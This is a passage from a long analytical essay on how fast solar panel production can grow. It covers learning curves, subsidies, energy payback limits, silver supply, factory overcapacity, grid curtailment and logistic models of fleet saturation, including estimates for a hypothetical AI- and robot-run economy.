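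Even if the learning curve is entirely causal, it relates price to cumulative production, so a forecaster who wants the price in 2035 has to assume a growth rate for production first. If annual shipments stayed at their 2025 level, each doubling of the cumulative total would take twice as long as the last. With a learning rate of 23%, the price would then fall by 5.7% a year during the next doubling and 2.9% a year during the one after. Lafond and colleagues assumed that production would keep growing at its historical rate, and noted that most experts expected slower growth.

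### Subsidies and Chinese industrial policy

Early panels were too expensive for all but a few uses, so the loop could not have started at market prices. Louwen and colleagues attribute much of the growth up to 2015 to government support, such as Germany's feed-in tariff, which guaranteed panel owners a price for each unit of electricity they sold to the grid. The German research institute Fraunhofer ISE describes Germany's renewable energy law of 2000 as the trigger, because it gave investors a workable business model.

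Chinese manufacturers built most of the factories that met the new demand. State banks lent them money cheaply, and local governments competed to attract them with land and tax breaks. This support let them expand ahead of demand and keep producing when profits were poor, which probably lowered prices faster than learning alone would have. Government policy can also raise prices. ITRPV links the 2025 price increase to Chinese market regulation.

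If installations double every three years, a subsidy of a fixed amount per watt costs ten times as much after ten years. Governments have to cut the rate as the market grows, and Spain's market almost disappeared in 2009 after a subsidised boom. Philipps and Warmuth now see the market moving from subsidies toward competitive contracts between solar plants and electricity buyers. A doubling time measured in the subsidy years therefore includes growth from subsidies that governments cannot expand indefinitely.

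### The energy needed to make more panels

Making a panel takes energy, and the panel's energy payback time is how long it takes to generate the same amount. If the industry had to run on its own panels, the payback time would limit how fast it could grow.

Suppose the fleet grows at a continuous rate r, and each panel takes T years to repay its energy. In a year, the industry adds new panels equal to r times the fleet, and making them uses r × T times the fleet's annual output. The remaining fraction of that output, available to everyone else, is

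1 − r × T

It reaches zero when r = 1/T. With a payback time of one year, the fleet can't grow at a rate above 1.0 per year, so it can't double in less than 0.69 years, or a little over eight months.

Louwen and colleagues reviewed 40 life-cycle studies and found that the energy payback time of solar panels fell from around five years in 1992 to about one year by the mid-2010s. The one-year figure assumes a sunny site with a capacity factor of almost 15%. At the actual world average of 12%, the payback time is 1.2 years. These studies usually credit a panel with the fuel that a power station would have burned to generate the same electricity. The payback time is longer if only the electricity is counted.

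In 2025, the fleet grew by about 27% of its average size that year. With an energy payback time of 1 to 1.2 years, making the new panels used energy equal to 27% to 32% of the fleet's output. The industry is well below its ceiling, and it also uses power from the rest of the grid.

The solar panel industry once grew too fast to generate more energy than it used. Michael Dale and Sally Benson of Stanford University calculated that around 2008 it consumed 75% more energy than its panels generated, according to Golden. They concluded that it had probably become a net producer in 2012 and would make up its accumulated energy deficit between 2015 and 2020. Louwen and colleagues later estimated that the industry had probably made up the deficit before 2012, although their most pessimistic case put the date as late as 2018.

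Golden credits the turnaround mainly to panels that took less energy to make, but slower growth could also explain it. In the IEA PVPS figures, new installations equalled about 60% of the year's average installed capacity in 2008 and 34% in 2012. That slowdown alone would have cut energy use from 175% of output to about 100%.

An industry can exceed the energy limit on its growth for years by using energy from outside, as solar did, and the limit rises as technology improves. Louwen and colleagues found that the energy needed to make a panel system falls by 12% to 13% with each doubling of total capacity, so it halves after about five doublings. They cite an earlier analysis that put the limit on sustainable growth for one panel type at around 7% a year because it assumed that energy use would never improve.

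### Growth in an economy run by AI and robots

The energy ceiling would matter more if production could expand without waiting for human workers. A 2026 analysis estimates how fast an economy could grow if AI and robots did all the work. It starts from US government tables for 2017 that record what each industry buys from the others. It then assumes that robots and computers replace human labour, that industries no longer need equipment only people use, that factories run as intensively as they would in an emergency, and that everything they produce is reinvested.

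If present-day solar panels supplied all the energy, generating equipment would take about 1.6 years to produce the energy used to build it, including the energy used to make all its indirect inputs. This limits power generation to a growth rate of 0.64 a year, a doubling every 13 months. The whole economy could grow at a rate of at most 0.48 a year, doubling every 17 months, because it also has to reproduce its other equipment. With today's mix of fuels, the economy could double in about seven months, because an oil or gas field produces the energy used to build it much sooner than a solar plant does, but this would emit vast amounts of carbon dioxide. Even with free energy, doubling the economy would take more than five months, because machine tools and steel would become the bottleneck.

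Most of a modern solar panel's mass protects it outdoors for decades. Panels don't need to last that long in an economy that doubles every few weeks, so the analysis also describes a solar power system designed to last one year. The panel is a plastic film that robots unroll over the ground and staple down. It contains two thin layers of perovskite, a light-absorbing crystal, and weighs about 100 grams per square metre, roughly a hundredth as much as a glass panel. The whole system, including iron-air batteries for the night and 1,000 kilometres of power lines, takes about ten days to generate the energy used to build it.

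Factories add to this. An ordinary factory spreads the energy of its own construction over decades of output, but in a fast-growing economy most factories are new and have produced little. The faster the growth, the more factory energy each panel has to carry. For the system with batteries and long power lines, the limit on the daily growth rate r satisfies

r × (10.4 + 154r) = 1

The 10.4 days are the energy payback time excluding factories, and the second term adds the energy used to build them. Solving the equation gives r = 0.054 a day and a doubling time of 13 days, compared with seven if factories took no energy to build. Including the time needed to process materials and build factories raises the doubling time to 16 days. Four versions of the system, with and without batteries and long power lines, give doubling times between nine and 23 days. Slow deliveries between factories could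 lengthen the doubling time to about a month.

These are upper limits on speed under generous assumptions, including decades of engineering progress, unlimited robot labour and factories close to one another. No manufacturer yet makes the perovskite panels at scale, and a catalyst in the batteries has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests. At about 100 TW of average output, five to six times the world's present energy use, the design would also need more caesium and iodine than known reserves contain. Seawater holds more iodine, and other designs might avoid caesium.

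The analysis's largest omission is the rest of the economy. Robots, vehicles and computer chips need longer supply chains than plastic film, and the analysis does not estimate how quickly factories could reproduce them with future technology. It also leaves out demand by assuming that the economy puts all its output into further growth. The result shows that energy need not prevent doubling within weeks, but it cannot be used to predict panel sales in an economy where people decide what to buy.

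Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note its authors call rough, gets similar speeds with a different method. It estimates how quickly robots could double in number once AI can direct them. US manufacturing produced $2.6 of value in 2022 for every $5.4 of physical capital, which implies that capital could reproduce itself in about two years. Allowing for better management by AI shortens the estimate to a year or less. These figures leave out the mines and power stations that supply manufacturing, so the 17-month figure for a solar-powered economy is a useful check.

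Solar projections normally assume a constant doubling time, but in Forethought's analysis of robot production, the doubling time gets shorter as production accumulates. If robots become half as expensive to make, the same resources yield twice as many, and their growth rate doubles. Based on learning curves in other industries, Forethought estimates that the cost would halve after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. Suppose it takes three doublings, and the first three last a year each. The next three would then take 18 months in total, the three after that would take nine months, and the total time would never exceed six years, however many doublings followed.

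Physical limits would stop the acceleration before then. Forethought puts the fastest plausible doubling time at days or weeks, because fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. These animals show that complex machinery can reproduce quickly, but they don't have to build steelworks or chip factories. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

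### Building factories in time

A new factory usually takes one to two years to build today, according to Forethought, and an ambitious project can finish in under a year. If production doubles every three years, a company that needs 18 months to build a factory must plan for a market 41% larger than when construction starts. If production doubles every year, the market would be 2.8 times as large. Faster growth makes investment riskier, since a forecast that is too high leaves the company with an idle factory.

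All stages of production also have to expand together. The polysilicon shortage around 2008 raised prices for the whole industry, even though panel assembly was not the bottleneck. No stage is short of capacity now. ITRPV puts the smallest capacities, those for polysilicon and wafers, at 1,230 GW a year, 74% more than the 706 GW shipped in 2025. If production doubled every three years, it would take more than two years to reach that level, and construction time would not limit output before then.

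### Silver and the switch to copper

Silver is a nearer limit than energy. Manufacturers print fine lines of it onto each cell to collect the current. ITRPV estimates that the most common cell type used about 10 milligrams per watt in 2025 and that panels shipped that year contained 7,244 tonnes, or 21% of the world's silver supply. pv magazine's *Silver demand from PV industry expected to drop 19% this year* (2026) reports a lower estimate from the consultancy Metals Focus of about 5,800 tonnes (186.6 million ounces).

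The world's mines produced 846.6 million ounces of silver (about 26,300 tonnes) in 2025, according to the Silver Institute's *Silver Market in a Deficit for Fifth Straight Year* (2026). At 10 milligrams per watt, that is enough for 2.6 TW of panels a year if no silver goes to other uses. If panel production doubled every three years, it would pass that level in 2031. Higher prices may not increase the silver supply much, because most silver comes from mines that mainly produce other metals, such as lead and zinc.

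ITRPV forecasts that silver use will fall to 6.3 milligrams per watt within ten years, a decline of about 4.5% a year. That is far too slow to offset the growth in production, which is 26% a year if production doubles every three years. At 6.3 milligrams per watt, making 7 TW of panels in 2035 would take 44,000 tonnes of silver, well above what mines produce in a year today. To keep total silver use at its 2025 level, manufacturers would have to use only about one milligram per watt.

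The price of silver is already pushing manufacturers to use less of it. Silver reached a record of more than $121 an ounce in January 2026. Even at the lower price of June 2026, ITRPV calculates that the silver in a panel costs about 2.5 cents per watt, compared with a price of 9 cents per watt for the whole panel at the end of 2025. For the panel price to follow the learning curve down to about one cent per watt, manufacturers would have to eliminate most of the silver.

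Copper is the obvious replacement, though it oxidises easily and can damage a cell if it spreads into the silicon. The Chinese manufacturer Longi planned to start mass-producing panels with copper contacts in the second quarter of 2026, according to pv magazine. Radovan Kopecek of the research institute ISC Konstanz argues in pv magazine that the industry could switch immediately. ITRPV gives a more cautious assessment. It lists the replacement of silver as certain for heterojunction cells, which already use copper pastes, but these made up only about 5% of shipments in 2025. Copper plating, the other main method, does not yet have a significant share of mass production.

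Even so, silver use is falling. Metals Focus expects solar demand for silver to fall by 19% in 2026, to about 151 million ounces. SolarPower Europe expects installations to fall by less than half that percentage, so most of the saving would come from using less silver per watt. TaiyangNews' *Silver Substitution Efforts To Lower Demand In Solar Sector In 2026* (2026) also reports that copper use is growing. If copper replaced silver gram for gram, even 226 TW of panels a year would need about 2.3 million tonnes for their cell contacts, roughly a tenth of what copper mines produce today.

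## How demand limits production

A lack of buyers, rather than any of these supply limits, held production back in 2025. Factories could have made about twice as many panels as they did.

### Capacity and production since 2018

In 2024 the world's factories could have made 1,405 GW of panels but made 726 GW, according to IEA PVPS's *Trends in Photovoltaic Applications 2025* (2025). Utilisation, which is production divided by manufacturing capacity, was 52%. A forecaster who mistook capacity for production would have started from almost double the true figure, a difference equal to nearly three years of growth at 26% a year. Earlier stages of the supply chain also had spare capacity, with utilisation of 53% for cells and just under 60% for both polysilicon and wafers, the thin slices of silicon that become cells.

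Factories need some spare capacity for maintenance and new equipment, but they used to have less of it. Utilisation stayed above 70% from 2015 to 2018 and is now around 60%, according to *Top ten solar manufacturers shipped over 500GW of modules in 2025* (Ramadan, 2026). Enerdata, which tracks the 40 largest manufacturers, reports a steeper drop. The table combines Enerdata's figures with polysilicon prices from IEA PVPS and from Bernreuter Research's *Polysilicon Industry Is Risking New Shortage* (2025).

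| Year | Panel capacity (GW a year) | Panel shipments (GW) | Utilisation | Polysilicon price per kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 250 | 172 | 69% | – |
| 2022 | – | 287 | – | $39 at the peak |
| 2023 | – | 519 | – | $7.28 at year end |
| 2024 | 1,039 | 687 | 66% | $4.42 at year end |
| 2025 | 1,315 | 643 | 49% | below $4.50 in June |

Capacity grew 5.3-fold in four years, while shipments grew 3.7-fold. Panels cost 38 cents per watt in 2019, and their price rose during the polysilicon shortage that peaked in 2022. The price then fell below 10 cents at the end of May 2024, less than the cost of making a panel, and was still about 9 cents at the end of 2025.

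Enerdata probably overstates how suddenly utilisation fell, because its capacity figure for 2024 is a quarter lower than IEA PVPS's. The China Photovoltaic Industry Association (CPIA) puts capacity in 2025 at 1,430 GW a year and production at 694 GW, according to TaiyangNews' *China Solar PV News Snippets*. The CPIA's growth rates imply that utilisation fell from 52% to 48%. Enerdata and the CPIA agree that factories ran at just under half their capacity in 2025.

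The surplus is also growing outside China. CPIA's figures imply that capacity in other countries grew by almost half in 2025, to 341 GW a year, while factories there made only 119 GW. India and the United States both tax imported panels and support local factories, so companies build new plants there while existing ones in China stand idle.

### What happens when capacity outgrows demand

Suppose factories can make 1,000 GW of panels a year and sell 700 GW. Capacity doubles every three years, and demand grows by 10% a year. After t years, utilisation is

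U(t) = 70% × 1.1^t / 2^(t/3)

| Year | Capacity (GW a year) | Demand (GW a year) | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 700 | 70% |
| 3 | 2,000 | 932 | 47% |
| 6 | 4,000 | 1,240 | 31% |
| 9 | 8,000 | 1,651 | 21% |

Utilisation halves about every five years, even though demand keeps growing. A forecaster who projected production from capacity would expect an eightfold increase in nine years, but production would rise only 2.4-fold.

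Companies would stop building long before year nine. Suppose they stop ordering new factories once utilisation drops to 50%, which happens after two and a half years. Factories take about 18 months to build, so capacity keeps doubling every three years until year four, as those already under construction open. It then levels off at about 2,500 GW a year, with utilisation down to 41%. Capacity stays flat for almost eight more years while demand grows enough to bring utilisation up to 85%, when the industry might need new factories again.

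The real industry may have a similar wait. On CPIA's figures, if production grew 10% a year and no factories closed, the factories of 2025 would reach 85% utilisation in about six years.

### Why manufacturers kept building

The shortage made polysilicon very profitable in 2022, and many companies ordered new plants at once. By the end of 2024 the industry could make 3.25 million tonnes a year, but it produced only 1.96 million. Producers had also accumulated 400,000 tonnes of unsold stock, according to Bernreuter Research. A company that decided to build when polysilicon sold for $39 per kilogram could be selling it for less than $5 when the plant opened.

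Large manufacturers also added capacity to take market share from their rivals. The four biggest Chinese polysilicon producers built two-thirds of the new capacity. Tongwei, the largest, tried to drive out weaker competitors with low prices, but Bernreuter Research reports that most of the newcomers had wealthy parent companies that could cover their losses.

Cheap loans and local government support helped the industry expand, and then helped it keep operating through the losses. Enerdata cites an estimate that Chinese solar companies receive subsidies worth 3.2% of their revenue, compared with an average of 0.9% in 15 other industries. A subsidy of that size can help a company survive a bad year, but it is too small to explain the glut by itself.

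Changes in technology also pushed companies to build. Wafers of a newer, more efficient type rose from 30% of the market to 70% during 2024. A manufacturer with older lines had to replace or convert them to keep its customers, even in a glut.

A factory's owner has little reason to close it while the price of panels covers materials, power and wages, because the construction cost is already spent. Idle lines can also restart when prices recover. Ramadan describes a loop in which any price rise brings more panels to market, and the extra supply pushes prices back down to cost or below.

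### The downturn of 2025 and 2026

Annual installations reached a record in 2025, but panel production probably fell. CPIA reports a 4.4% drop in output, close to the drop in shipments that Enerdata reports. Jäger-Waldau reports a rise but mostly counts cells, and CPIA reports that cell production grew by only 0.5%, to 757 GW. Enerdata suggests that developers installed some panels left over from earlier years. A forecaster who used installations to measure production would have missed the fall.

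The ten largest solar manufacturers lost $4.5 billion in 2024, according to the IEA. Longi cut nearly 30% of its workforce in the second quarter of that year. In 2026 another Chinese manufacturer, TCL Solar, still expected to lose at least 3.6 billion yuan in the first half of the year.

The IEA also reports that, since its previous review, companies have completed or cancelled more factory projects than they have announced. In May 2026 the French company Carbon abandoned a factory that would have made 5 GW of panels a year, along with their cells and wafers. Photowatt, one of the world's oldest panel manufacturers, had closed in early 2025.

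To reduce the surplus, the Chinese government tightened its criteria for new factories, and 33 Chinese polysilicon and solar companies agreed in December 2024 to cut output. Ramadan reports that world polysilicon production then fell for the first time in PV Tech's data. Closing plants permanently has proved harder. In mid-2026 China could still make about three times as much polysilicon as the market needed, according to the research firm CRU in TaiyangNews' *PV Market Faces Lower Demand And Persistent Overcapacity*. CRU found that few manufacturers had gone bankrupt and that mergers had barely changed capacity. New Chinese standards for panel efficiency and factory energy use, due in early 2027, could force some older lines to close if officials enforce them strictly.

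Bernreuter Research warned in 2025 that closing too many plants could cause a new shortage by 2028, as the closures of 2018 to 2020 did. The warning accompanied a forecast of 1,900 GW of installations in 2029, nearly three times the 2025 level. Demand is falling in 2026, so a shortage by 2028 looks unlikely.

Demand then fell because China changed how it pays for solar power. New solar farms used to receive a fixed price for their electricity, but since June 2025 they have had to compete in auctions and sell at market prices. Developers rushed to finish projects before the change. China's installations in the first nine months of 2026 were almost 55% lower than a year earlier, according to *China Renewable Energy Market Forecast Cut by 13 Percent* (Kizhakedath, 2026).

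That comparison exaggerates the market's weakness, because the rush inflated the 2025 figure. According to CRU, installations in the first five months of 2026 were 70% lower than in the same months of 2025 but only 25% lower than in 2024.

Øvrebø's *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft* (2026) reports that the IEA now expects world installations to fall from 634 GW in 2025 to 547 GW in 2026, the first decline in over a decade. BloombergNEF expects 556 GW, with Chinese installations down 37%. Power Technology's *Global solar PV additions to fall in 2026 for first time* (2026) reports that the research firm GlobalData also blames policy changes in the United States and Pakistan for the expected decline.

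Exports have not filled the gap. When the Strait of Hormuz was blocked in 2026, buyers turned to solar as an alternative to imported fuel. Enerdata reports that China's solar exports doubled in March to 68 GW. But over the first five months, cell and panel exports were only 12% higher than a year earlier, and CRU expected the full-year total to be slightly below 2025's.

### Why each additional panel is worth less

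All the solar panels in a region generate most of their power at the same time of day, so every new plant competes with those already there. In most wholesale electricity markets, the running cost of the most expensive plant needed to meet demand sets the price in each hour. Solar plants burn no fuel, so they run first. As their number grows, fewer expensive plants are needed around midday, and the price falls for everyone selling then, including the solar plants.

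Suppose electricity sells for $20 per megawatt-hour (MWh) during the six sunniest hours and $80 for the rest of the day. The average price is $65. A solar plant that generates 80% of its output in those six hours earns an average of $32 per MWh.

Eventually midday output exceeds what a region can use, and operators have to switch panels off. We can estimate how quickly this curtailment grows with a simple model of an isolated region that uses a constant 1 GW and has no batteries. On a clear day, its solar output follows half a sine wave, rising from zero at 6 a.m. to a peak at noon and falling back to zero at 6 p.m.

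Panels with a peak output of 1 GW meet 32% of the region's demand, and the region uses everything they produce. Doubling the panels raises that share only to 42%, because 34% of the larger fleet's output is wasted. The second gigawatt therefore adds less than a third as much useful energy as the first. If the region then added one more panel, 87% of that panel's output would be surplus. Published curtailment rates are averages for all plants, so they understate how much of a new plant's output would be wasted.

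Real grids differ widely in how much solar they can absorb. IEA PVPS reports these measurements for 2024:

- Cyprus curtailed 29% of its renewable electricity, up from 3.3% in 2022.
- Chile curtailed 5.9 TWh of solar and wind power, more than twice as much as in 2023. Some plants in the sunny north lost over half their annual output because there were too few power lines to the south.
- Spain curtailed less than 1% over the year, but its wholesale prices were negative for more than 650 hours. That is equal to about 15% of all daylight hours.
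- Australia's national grid curtailed 1.17%, although plants in South Australia increasingly switched off because prices were too low.

Spain has one of the highest solar shares in the world, with enough panels to supply about 31% of its electricity demand. Its low curtailment rate shows that a large grid can absorb much more solar than Cyprus's small one, but negative prices there still reduce what a new plant can earn. In response to the same problem, Germany suspends its guaranteed payments to new solar plants when prices are negative.

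More countries are reaching this stage. Solar could supply over 10% of electricity demand in 35 countries at the end of 2025, up from 18 two years earlier, according to pv magazine's *Solar approaches 3 TW, but the industry faces new challenges*.

Developers also need a connection to the grid, and in many places they now wait longer for permits and connections than for panels. The journalist Manish Kumar reports that S&P Global Energy named grid bottlenecks as a central constraint on growth in its outlook for 2026.

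Cheaper panels can do little about this. A fact sheet by de l’Épine (2025), in *Trends in Photovoltaic Applications 2025*, values the 2024 installation market at $410 billion, or 68 cents per watt installed. At 10 cents per watt, panels account for about 15% of that, so even free panels would not offset the halved selling price in the example above.

Recent sales suggest that demand responds weakly to panel prices. According to the IEA, prices have fallen by around 50% since 2023. Annual installations grew by 50% between 2023 and 2025, which implies a price elasticity of about 0.6. Comparing 2025 with 2022, and using pv magazine's figure of a 60% price fall in China, gives about 1.2. These estimates are rough because interest rates, tariffs and Chinese policy changed over the same years, but both are far below the 2.6 required for the price loop at a 23% learning rate.

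### Whether new uses could absorb the panels

Casey Handmer, who founded a company that makes fuel from solar power, argues that demand is far from its limit. In *Radical Energy Abundance* (2023), Handmer puts the potential market at about 30 TW of panels for electricity and 400 TW for synthetic fuels. Together, these are 145 times the capacity installed at the end of 2025, or about seven more doublings. In Handmer's view, each fall in the cost of solar power opens another market, first by replacing other power plants, then by supplying industrial heat, and later by making fuel, fresh water and metals such as aluminium.

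Handmer also wrote that developers could not get enough panels and that production was growing by 40% to 50% a year. Both claims soon stopped being true. In 2024, production grew by 18.5% and almost half the world's manufacturing capacity stood idle. The long-run argument could still be right, because it depends on uses that hardly exist yet.

Handmer expects cheap batteries to move solar power from midday to the evening and night. In the isolated region with 2 GW of panels, a 5.2 GWh battery could store the whole midday surplus. If no energy were lost in storage, this would raise solar's share of demand from 42% to 64%.

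The world added 108 GW of battery storage in 2025, about 40% more than in 2024, according to TaiyangNews' *IEA: Solar PV Leads Global Energy Supply Growth For 1st Time*. The IEA reports that the price of battery packs has fallen by 30% since 2023.

If those batteries can run for three hours at full power, they hold 324 GWh. The panels installed in 2025 generate about 2,000 GWh on an average day, so the new batteries could shift around 16% of that. Shifting a third would take about twice as many batteries. If battery sales kept growing by 40% a year and solar installations stayed level, the industry would be adding that many each year within two to three years.

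Batteries could soon relieve much of the midday glut from new panels, though existing panels need them too. They are less useful for moving power from summer to winter, because a battery that charges once a year earns very little. Batteries also help only if their owners use them. More than 20 Chinese provinces require new wind and solar projects to include storage, but IEA PVPS reports that much of it sits idle.

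World electricity demand grew by about 3%, or roughly 900 TWh, in 2025. At a capacity factor of 12%, the panels installed that year can generate about 730 TWh a year. Solar already met two-thirds of the growth in China's electricity demand, according to PV Tech's *Global solar generation met three-quarters of new power demand in 2025*.

If the world's solar panel factories ran at full capacity, the panels they made in a year could generate about 1,500 TWh annually, well above the present yearly growth in electricity demand. Solar would then have to replace existing power plants. That is harder than competing with new ones, because the owners of existing plants have already paid to build them and only need to cover fuel and upkeep.

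Electric cars add demand, but not enough to close this gap. Drivers bought 17 million in 2024. If each uses 2.5 MWh a year, supplying them takes about 40 GW of panels, which is 3% of one year's manufacturing capacity.

Installations outside China grew from 245 GW in 2024 to 283 GW in 2025, according to *14th Snapshot of Global PV Markets* (de l'Épine, 2026). This growth of about 15%, down from 26% the year before, corresponds to a doubling time of about five years. India accounted for nearly two-thirds of the increase, partly because developers there were hurrying to finish projects before new rules on locally made components took effect. Outside China and India, installations grew by only 7%.

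If installations outside China keep growing by 15% a year, they will reach about 570 GW in 2030. Even if China again installed 415 GW, as it did in 2025, the world total would be just under 1 TW, or about 70% of what factories could already make in 2025. The IEA forecasts less, at 3.6 TW of new solar between 2026 and 2031, or 600 GW a year (Touriño Jacobo, 2026, *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031*).

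De l'Épine concludes that the market cannot reach 1 TW a year until Africa and Latin America develop. Poorer countries can adopt solar quickly once panels are cheap. Pakistan installed about 18 GW in 2024, more than any country except China, the United States and India. But growth can soon run into limits. Solar may already supply 28% of Pakistan's electricity demand, and its grid wastes an unknown but significant amount. Growth isn't assured elsewhere either, as installations in South Africa slowed to 1.2 GW in 2024.

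In Patel's interview *China is killing the US on energy*, Handmer predicts that AI companies will turn to solar for their data centres because they need more power than gas turbines can supply. Patel objects that these companies are choosing natural gas even for data centres that will open years from now. Handmer replies that the companies care more about speed than the price of electricity, and that a gas pipeline can supply a large site quickly. But manufacturers have sold almost all the turbines they can make before about 2030, so Handmer expects solar to take over as demand grows.

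Data centres are a small market for solar panels so far. US buyers signed long-term contracts for 15 to 25 GW of solar in 2024, and data centres accounted for almost 60% of that. To supply 200 GW of data centres running day and night, developers would need batteries and about 800 GW of panels at sunny sites with a capacity factor of 25%. Spread over six years, that is 133 GW of panels a year, enough to raise the utilisation of today's factories from 48% to about 58%.

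**Synthetic fuels.** Fuels make up over 90% of the market Handmer describes, so the case for many more doublings depends mainly on them. Handmer's company uses solar electricity to make natural gas from water and atmospheric carbon dioxide. Handmer expects such fuels to be cheaper than fossil fuels once solar electricity costs less than $10 per MWh.

The cheapest projects are close to that price. The lowest bid in 2024 was $12.9 per MWh in Saudi Arabia, compared with $30 in India and $39 in Germany. If half the energy is lost in conversion, electricity at $10 per MWh adds $20 to the cost of each MWh of fuel. The equipment adds to that cost, and if it runs only on solar power it is idle at night, so its cost is spread over less fuel.

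The market for hydrogen made with solar power, a simpler fuel and an ingredient in others, has developed slowly. Sixty countries have a hydrogen strategy, according to IEA PVPS. But Germany has built only about 150 MW of the 13.4 GW of electrolysers, the machines that split water to make hydrogen, announced for 2030. India invited bids for 1.5 GW of electrolysers in 2024 but cancelled the tenders in mid-2025.

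## What happens to production as the fleet nears its final size

Whichever new uses succeed, the world will eventually have as many solar panels in service as people want. Forecasters call this number the saturation level, K. Production can fall a long way before the fleet reaches K, but it continues afterward because owners replace panels that wear out.

### The logistic curve and the peak in additions

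The commonest model of growth toward a limit is the logistic curve, an S-curve that starts out exponential, slows and levels off. If N is the fleet and r is its early growth rate, then

dN/dt = r × N × (1 − N/K)

While the fleet is small, the factor (1 − N/K) is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. As N approaches K, this factor and the yearly additions to the fleet both shrink toward zero. Additions peak at rK/4 when the fleet is half its final size, because N × (1 − N/K) reaches its maximum of K/4 there.

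Once the fleet is full, factories only have to replace panels that wear out. If panels last L years, that takes K/L a year.

Suppose K is 75 TW, within the 60 to 80 TW range of the planning scenarios Jäger-Waldau cites, and panels last 30 years. Replacing old panels then takes 2.5 TW a year, less than twice the 1.4 TW that factories had the capacity to make in 2024. With r = 0.25, a doubling time of 2.8 years, additions peak at 0.25 × 75 / 4 = 4.7 TW a year. The equation gives additions of 0.71 TW a year for the fleet at the end of 2025, almost exactly what the world was installing, and puts the peak in late 2038. Production has to double only 2.7 times from 0.7 TW a year to reach the 4.7 TW peak, and 1.8 times to reach the final level of 2.5 TW.

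The peak in production is hard to predict from annual installations because they are still growing quickly a few years before it. Installations grow at a rate of r × (1 − 2N/K), which has fallen only by half when the fleet reaches a quarter of K. In this example that happens in 2034, when installations are still growing by 13% a year, and the peak follows 4.4 years later. Total capacity is an even worse guide, because in the year when production stops growing, the fleet is still growing fast enough to double in five and a half years.

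### Factories built for the peak

The panels that wear out in 2038 date from 2008, when the market was tiny, so nearly all the panels made in that peak year go to new sites. After that, additions to the fleet fall much faster than replacements rise. If every panel lasts exactly 30 years, production drops by 70% in ten years and reaches about 0.9 TW a year around 2053. Factories built for the peak would then run at about a fifth of their capacity. In 2068 the panels from the peak year all wear out, and production returns to 4.7 TW a year.

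Real panels fail at different ages, which spreads out these waves until production settles near 2.5 TW a year. Even then, factories built for the peak run at only 53% of capacity. Utilisation was about the same in 2024, a year of heavy losses for manufacturers.

A larger market doesn't change this. The ratio of peak additions to replacement is

(rK/4) / (K/L) = rL/4

and K cancels out. The table repeats the example for a fleet of 22 TW, the level in an IEA scenario for net-zero emissions by 2050, and for the 430 TW that Handmer considers possible.

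| Final fleet (TW) | Peak additions (TW a year) | Year of peak | Replacement (TW a year) | Doublings of production from 0.7 TW a year to the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 1.4 | 2033 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| 75 | 4.7 | 2038 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| 430 | 27 | 2045 | 14 | 5.3 |

If a 22 TW fleet is enough, the factories that existed in 2025 could meet peak demand. A final fleet 20 times as large postpones the peak by only 12 years.

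The table assumes the same growth rate in every case, which may be too fast for the largest fleet. The working paper *Growth dynamics of energy technologies* reports that energy technologies that grew larger have consistently taken longer to do so. If solar follows this pattern, a 430 TW fleet would take longer to build than the table implies, and production would fall less after its peak.

### Replacement waves

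Le Bihan, Lapi and Halloy (2025), in *Beyond 2050*, modelled the same transition with panels that fail at different ages. They fitted logistic curves to the fleets in published energy scenarios and took panel lifetimes from a Weibull distribution, which engineers often use to describe when equipment fails. Production in any year equals the growth of the fleet plus replacements for the panels that fail that year, including panels that were themselves replacements.

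One study found that the outcome depends mainly on the ratio of the deployment time, 1/r, to the average lifetime of a panel. When this ratio is below about 0.3, production overshoots its final level and then oscillates. When it is higher, production climbs smoothly to the replacement level and stays there. Most of the solar scenarios have deployment times of four to six years, which gives ratios of 0.15 to 0.2 if panels last about 30 years. Wind turbines wear out sooner and are deployed a little more slowly, so their ratio is high enough to avoid the overshoot.

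In the IEA's net-zero scenario, with an average panel life of 28 years, production peaks around 2035 at more than 1.5 times its final level of 0.8 TW a year. It then falls by 50% and rises by 80%, all in less than 20 years. Production settles within 5% of its final level nearly 70 years after the peak. Le Bihan and colleagues estimate that the fall could eliminate almost a million manufacturing jobs.

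In a scenario with 86 TW of panels, production settles at 3 TW a year and swings less, but only because the fleet takes longer to fill. Although the paper describes the overshoot as proportional to the ratio of deployment time to panel lifetime, its derivation implies the inverse, that faster deployment causes a larger overshoot.

The oscillations depend heavily on when owners replace their panels. If lifetimes vary twice as widely around the average, production rises by only 25% after its low point. Shorter lifetimes also make the oscillations smaller. With a 15-year life, which IEA PVPS reports for some large plants, a 75 TW fleet needs 5 TW of replacements a year, slightly more than the peak in annual additions. Production would then stay within about 12% of 5 TW a year, even if every panel failed at the same age.

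Le Bihan and colleagues take the growth of the fleet as given and calculate the production it requires. They acknowledge that factory capacity could instead limit the fleet's growth, in which case production levels off without an overshoot. Owners may also replace working panels with better ones, and a glut would encourage this by making new panels cheap. The real drop is therefore likely to be smaller than the modeled drop, though judging by the last few years, manufacturers won't avoid overbuilding by themselves.

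### Why early data cannot reveal the final size

These calculations all need a value for K, but early growth contains almost no information about it, because K affects the logistic equation only through N/K, which is close to zero while the fleet is small. With 3 TW in service and r = 0.25, annual installations would grow by 25.9% a year if the final fleet were 75 TW and by 28.0% if it were 430 TW. Nobody could detect this difference of about two percentage points, since growth in a typical year differs from its average by roughly 20.

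The forecaster also has to choose a type of curve. The main alternative to the logistic is the Gompertz curve:

dN/dt = c × N × ln(K/N)

Here c sets how quickly growth slows. The fleet's growth rate, c × ln(K/N), falls by the same percentage every year from the start, so the fleet never grows exponentially. Additions peak earlier than in the logistic curve, when the fleet reaches 37% of K, and then decline more gradually.

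Both curves have three unknowns, so three equally spaced data points determine each one exactly. The next table shows both curves fitted to the IEA PVPS figures for the fleet. An exponential has only two unknowns, so it is fitted to the first and last points.

| Years used | Logistic: final fleet (TW) | Gompertz: final fleet (TW) | Logistic: fleet in 2050 (TW) | Gompertz: fleet in 2050 (TW) | Exponential: fleet in 2050 (TW) |
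|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005, 2015, 2025 | 3.7 | 270 | 3.7 | 62 | 11,000 |
| 2011, 2018, 2025 | 11 | about 1.4 million | 11 | 330 | 2,300 |
| 2015, 2020, 2025 | no limit | no limit | – | – | 1,800 |

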